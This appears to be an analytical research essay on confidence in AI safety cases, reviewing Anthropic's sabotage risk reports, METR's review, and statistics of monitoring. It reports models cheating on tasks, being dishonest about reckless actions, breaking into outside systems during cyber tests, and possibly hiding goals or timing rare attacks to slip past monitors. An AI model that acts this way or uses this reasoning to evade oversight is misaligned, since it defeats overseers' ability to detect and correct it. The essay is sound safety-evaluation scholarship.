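In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier techniques of this kind, looking for cases where they failed. They found implausible results for nine. The other three lacked a worked example that the researchers could reproduce or adapt.

Graydon and Holloway applied one technique to a safety argument for a system with 21 hazards and good evidence that the developers had dealt with each. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with clearly inadequate evidence, the overall score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. When they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.08, although the system had not changed. Under another technique, an assessor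 with only 0.1% confidence that the list of hazards was complete would still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) explain how results like the 86% arise. Many techniques add up the probability that the system is safe over every combination of true and false premises, so someone has to guess, for example, how likely the system is to be safe if the hazard list is incomplete. If the guess is high, the total stays high. They instead calculate a lower limit that assumes zero probability of safety when a premise is false, and it gave sensible results on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

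Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound, so an assessor would already have rejected a case with a distrusted hazard list. This answers the counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway's broader objection is that nobody has shown the numbers are trustworthy. The inputs are mostly expert opinion without a record of accuracy, and people may trust a precise result more than a verbal judgement based on equally little evidence. Graydon and Holloway wanted to see whether different assessors reach similar figures and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

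Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. At most two named Assurance 2.0 as a method for gaining confidence. Several doubted that one could reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

The best defence of the calculation is that it can reveal a weak point that is hard to see in a verbal argument. Bloomfield and Rushby model a software test whose oracle may be faulty. A system that passes has a 99.5% probability of being correct, but an incorrect system would also pass 33% of the time. Part of this problem comes from the oracle. If the developers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, the share of incorrect systems that pass falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby say they invented the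 inputs, but the advice to examine the oracle doesn't depend on the exact values. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about software for Assurance 2.0, accordingly limits numerical doubt to tasks such as tracking the weak and strong parts of an argument and comparing arguments, and excludes it from overall decisions.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the argument

A safety case can contain two kinds of probability that are easy to confuse. One is part of the claim, as in "The model fails on fewer than 1% of tasks", and the other is confidence in the argument for the claim, as in "We are 95% confident in the argument for this claim." Barrett and colleagues compare the second kind to a weather forecaster's record. If it is sunny on 19 of every 20 days for which she forecasts sun, one can have 95% confidence in such a forecast. AI developers have no comparable record,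 because nobody has counted how often safety arguments like theirs turn out to be right.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how to combine the two probabilities:

overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the yearly probability of a disaster is one in ten million according to a safety case, and a reader has 95% confidence in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the reader thinks the probability could be one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, or 500 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

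Keeping the overall risk below two in ten million would take 99.99% confidence in the argument. With seven components, the sum-of-doubts rule would require about 99.9986% confidence in each, and no panel of experts could credibly give a figure that high. The developer would do better to reduce the risk that remains if the argument is wrong, for instance by limiting which systems the model can reach.

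## What AI developers' safety reports say about their verdicts

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports that use test results to argue how risky a particular model is. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". The later reports also state their conclusions in words instead of numbers. Their arguments still contain a prior, a verdict and a false-negative rate, mostly in words, and readers can identify these to see how much each contributes to the conclusion.

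### The argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 assesses the risk that the model would use its access to an organisation's systems in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by corrupting safety research. Most of the argument concerns "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues across many situations and tries to hide. Each of Anthropic's four main claims has a counterpart in the calculations used for the coding audit.

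| Anthropic's claim | Its role |
|---|---|
| A model trained by its current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have such goals | Prior |
| The assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them | Verdict (a pass) |
| Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be able to hide them from the assessment | False-negative rate |
| Its limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Harm if the pass is wrong |

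Anthropic bases its prior mainly on experience. People had used its earlier models widely without seeing warning signs, and Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 rate each training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it rewarded seeking power or influence, and no score exceeded 18. Researchers who had deliberately trained misaligned models had found it hard to make the misalignment coherent or subtle.

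The evidence on whether Opus 4.6 could hide misbehavior is more varied. The model made careless mistakes, such as deleting files by accident, which suggests that it could not keep up a deception through a long series of tests. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded 18% of the time. Anthropic infers that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would almost certainly get caught. If attempts were independent, such a model would succeed three times in a row only 0.6% of the time, but one that had found a reliable way past the monitor would do much better. Anthropic also tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but had no confidence in the result because it had not brought out the model's full ability.

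Anthropic gives no probabilities for "relatively unlikely" or "very unlikely", and readers could reasonably interpret these phrases in quite different ways. The next table shows how much this matters, assuming the assessment never flags a sound model.

| Prior probability of a dangerous goal | Chance that the model could hide it | Probability of a dangerous goal after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
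| 20% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% |

The first two rows are both fair readings of Anthropic's words, but the probability in one is more than 20 times that in the other. In the last two rows, the reader has no idea whether the model could hide a goal.

Even the right numbers might be misleading, because the prior and the false-negative rate depend partly on the same assumption about how well models can hide warning signs. The lack of warning signs from earlier models is reassuring only if those models could not have hidden them. If Anthropic underestimates its models' ability to hide them, both numbers are too low. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle behave well for months after release to avoid getting caught, but considers this very unlikely without earlier, clumsier failures.

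The claim about hiding also doesn't cover a model that turns harmful only in some rare situation. An assessment that never creates that situation can miss the problem even if the model hides nothing. Anthropic calls its case against such behaviour "somewhat weaker" and assumes that some of it may exist undiscovered, so it relies on safeguards to limit the harm.

The report describes eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and grades the reasons for thinking each one unlikely as strong, moderate or weak. The model's lack of inclination is a strong reason for three of the eight and a moderate one for the rest. Monitoring is a moderate reason for five and a weak one for three. For two dangers, quiet underperformance in safety research and the manipulation of government decisions, lack of inclination is the only strong reason and monitoring is weak. A missed fault in the assessment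 would damage the argument most in these two cases.

Anthropic gives counts for one part of the monitoring, an AI supervisor that flagged 91% of 187 synthetic attack transcripts and all or nearly all of three smaller sets. In real use, the supervisor produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the second model's filtering or the process as a whole. The 91% is therefore the chance that the supervisor flags an attack it examines, and readers don't know how likely a person is to hear about that attack.

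### What METR's agreement depended on

METR, the independent evaluator, studied an unredacted version of this argument and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and agreed with three of the four main claims. It marked the fourth, that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals, "Uncertain" and wrote that the evidence did not amount to strong support.

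METR had two main reasons. The first was that it expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in enough depth how this affected the model's behaviour. The second was that METR knew of misbehaviour the assessment had not caught. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways. None of the misbehaviour showed a coherent hidden goal, but it made METR suspect that the assessment had missed other things.

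METR's rating of the claim about hiding belongs nearer the last two rows of the table above than the first two. In that case, a clean assessment does little more than halve the probability of a dangerous goal, so most of the confidence has to come from other sources. METR accepted Anthropic's prior, though it thought the changes since Opus 4.5 might be too large for that model's record to give strong assurance. It also accepted the limits on what Opus 4.6 could do in secret, but wanted them measured better. It said it would be less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

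Those weeks are good evidence that the model does not misbehave openly, since millions of people would have had a chance to notice. They are much weaker evidence that it has no harmful aim, because a model waiting for a later opportunity to commit sabotage would also have behaved well during that period. Some of the feared harms, such as tampering with a later model's training data, would also take longer to appear. Anthropic did not monitor for sabotage outside the company and relied on people to report what they saw.

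This evidence also arrived too late for the decision to release the model. The full text of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) excluded most evidence from after the release of the model it assessed, so that the argument could also apply to later models. A developer that releases a model in stages, first to its staff and then to a few customers, can use experience from the earlier stages, but each stage needs an argument that doesn't rely on good results from the next one.

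METR also found a problem with an internal survey that Anthropic cited to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to do this within three months. Originally, three had thought this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have put pressure on them. Readers need to know the original count, 5 of 16, to interpret the final count of 0 of 16.

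Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. If it had been likely to veto a hostile review, a favourable one would be weak evidence, because readers would only ever see favourable ones. This is less of a worry because METR was free to disclose that it was conducting a review, so people would have noticed if none appeared, and because the published text contains serious criticism. METR wants to limit such veto rights to redactions in future. It had also sent Anthropic a first draft, and Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. The revisions probably improved the report, but METR's final ratings apply only to the revised argument.

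### Better behaviour and higher risk

In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned yet but rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire skilled guides for harder climbs. Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models, and Anthropic's staff let it do more without supervision. A new model can therefore receive a better safety verdict than its predecessor and still pose more risk.

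The update also explains more clearly what a clean assessment can mean: the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, it has some and hid them, or it has some that the assessment didn't bring out. Anthropic was "moderately confident" that the model could not have hidden such tendencies, based on tests of how well it keeps secrets. Its main evidence against the third possibility was monitored use by its own staff, which included realistic opportunities for the model to cause harm. It conceded that a new way of using the model could still bring out tendencies it had not seen.

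The grades in Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview are lower than those in its February report. The update covers six of the earlier eight dangers, and the model's lack of inclination is no longer a strong reason for dismissing any of them. Anthropic also gave less weight to experience with earlier models, because the gap in ability between Mythos Preview and its predecessor was larger than usual. Both reports reach the same final verdict, "very low", so a reader learns more from these changes.

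One argument in the update contains an error that matters for single verdicts. Anthropic wants to show that if Mythos Preview ever attacked, it would probably attack more than once, giving the monitors more chances to catch it. The argument assumes that the model has many good opportunities and attacks on each independently with the same small probability. The model's best choice is the probability that makes exactly one attack most likely, but Anthropic points out that even then there is a 63% chance that it will attack either never or at least twice.

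The 63% is correct, but it includes the cases in which the model never attacks:

| Number of attacks | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Exactly one | 37% |
| Two or more | 26% |

Among the cases with at least one attack, 58% have exactly one and 42% have several. If the model attacked more rarely, the share with exactly one would be higher. The calculation shows that a model choosing at random in this way cannot make a single attack more than about 37% likely when it has many opportunities, but not that a model that attacks will probably do so again. Anthropic used the probability over all models of this kind where it needed the probability among those that attack, much as the doctors in the COVID-19 example gave the test's sensitivity when asked about patients with a positive result. It also argued that the model would be bad at choosing its rate, which may be true, and the conclusion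 depends more on that argument than on the 63%.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it writes that it now assesses this risk "as low rather than very low". Citing its August Risk Report, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

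The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's August argument in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would show up in only a few. It breaks each part down into the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic judges that the claims about these factors support a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less sure of those claims.

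This is a sensible response to a surprise. The incidents had shown that Anthropic's assessments could miss serious misbehaviour, which is a reason to trust the next clean assessment less. Suppose the yearly risk is one in a million if the argument is right and one in 1,000 if it is wrong. By Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, the overall risk rises nearly fivefold if confidence in the argument falls from 99% to 95%, even though no step of the argument has changed.

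Mowshowitz thinks the argument is still weaker than it looks. Several claims assume that the models have little ability to act covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that these claims would fail together if the assumption were false. Most of the evidence for the assumption comes from tests, which a covert model might recognise. He also objects to the claim that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from widespread misalignment that Anthropic had not discovered. If such misalignment existed, it would already have escaped the assessments and the monitors, so the safeguards would probably be working less well than usual. This objection is strong, because the safeguards' average success rate overstates how well they work on models that earlier checks have missed.

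He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, because by his account it ran a test 141,006 times with unintended internet access and found out only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. He still agrees with the final rating of "low" and praises Anthropic for disclosing so much that it could have kept to itself.

It is hard to tell how large this change was, because the words have not had fixed meanings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, uses "very low", "very low but not negligible" and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for different dangers, then summarises all of them as "low". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the risk from Opus 4.6 as "low, but not negligible", without the "very". The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released between the April and August reports, says that the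 alignment risk "remains" low. The August rating would look worse to someone who had read the April update, but unchanged to someone who had read only that card.

### Harm rates without counts

The verbal levels are based on test results, which developers often report without the figures a reader needs to assess them. In a review she calls preliminary, Kaur examined nine public disclosures about leading AI models. She found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for how often a model produced something harmful, and no statement of how strongly the trials depended on one another.

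The exception appears to be a result in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. For four of 328 harmful prompts, the model gave a response that was worse than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and users receive individual responses. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was bad, there were between four and 20 bad responses, so the rate per response in this test was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card doesn't give the exact rate.

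Some newer figures have similar gaps. In the April update, Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its reckless actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single outputs of the model). The update gives neither the number of completions nor the number of cases. The rate also comes from the monitoring pipeline, so it excludes any cases the pipeline missed. A rate of 0.0002% would still mean 2,000 cases in a billion completions.

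The same update gives usable counts elsewhere. Anthropic tested the second stage of its monitoring, which decides what a researcher sees, by mixing five transcripts from a staff exercise into a day of real traffic. The second stage forwarded four of the five. Because Anthropic published these counts, a reader can calculate that the 95% lower bound on the stage's detection rate is only 34%.

### A reporting template and its costs

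Kaur proposes that developers complete a standard form with 22 fields for each type of harm and each model before they use a clean result in a safety case. The developer records the number of trials, the number of harmful results, and whether a trial is a prompt or a whole red-team campaign. The developer also states how often the procedure catches unsafe models, how often it flags acceptable ones, the prior odds, and how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Another field is for the strongest claim the test design can support, and the last is for whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test of this kind to rule out.

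Her form is for red-team tests, but some of its questions are also useful for an alignment assessment. The next table lists answers to those questions, taken from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| How many trials were there? | Many kinds of test and monitored use, with no overall count |
| How many revealed a dangerous coherent goal? | None |
| How often does the assessment catch faulty models? | It catches "at least the large majority" of the planted behaviours studied, in weaker models |
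| How often does it flag sound ones? | Neither of two in one exercise, and all four, less seriously, in another |
| What are the prior odds? | A dangerous goal is "relatively unlikely" |
| How much worse is a wrong release than a needless delay? | No answer |

Kaur argues that completing the form takes little effort because developers already have the data. This is true of the counts, which developers have no good reason to leave out. It is much less true of fields that Kaur herself considers hard to fill in, such as how often a test flags acceptable models and how closely the test resembles real attacks. The prior odds and the relative severity of the two mistakes are judgements, and a company that published them would show the public how much danger it accepts.

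Publishing more can also make a test less useful. Anthropic removed a description of known weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of the April update because future models might learn about the weaknesses from training data. A developer could instead give such details to an outside reviewer, as Anthropic did with METR, and publish the counts.

There is also a reasonable case for stating risk levels in words. Nobody has measured how often Anthropic's training methods produce a model with a hidden goal, so a prior of 3.7% would be more precise than the evidence justifies. Graydon and Holloway raised this objection to numerical confidence in safety arguments generally. Words can still show the direction of a change, as when Anthropic stopped calling lack of inclination a strong reason. A panel of experts may also agree more easily on "very low" than on a figure.

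However, nobody can check "very low" against what happens later. OpenAI's researchers made forecasts that could be proved wrong when they used simulated deployments to predict how often a new model would misbehave. For one behaviour, the forecast was about 20 times too low, and because they had stated a number, they could discover the error and look for its cause. Few developers could make such a forecast for a catastrophe, but developers could make one for the milder failures that the same assessment is supposed to find.

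Developers can also combine verbal risk levels with numbers. METR complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. But the Anthropic report on that model does list numerical conditions under which its argument should no longer be trusted for later models. For example, a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena or training with at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning would be a clear reason for concern. The April update has no such list and says only that Anthropic would probably repeat its analysis after any training run that might change the result. A developer that prefers verbal levels could keep such a list and also publish the range of probabilities that each level covers. Readers could then tell whether a move from "very low" to "low" means the estimated risk has doubled or grown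 a hundredfold.
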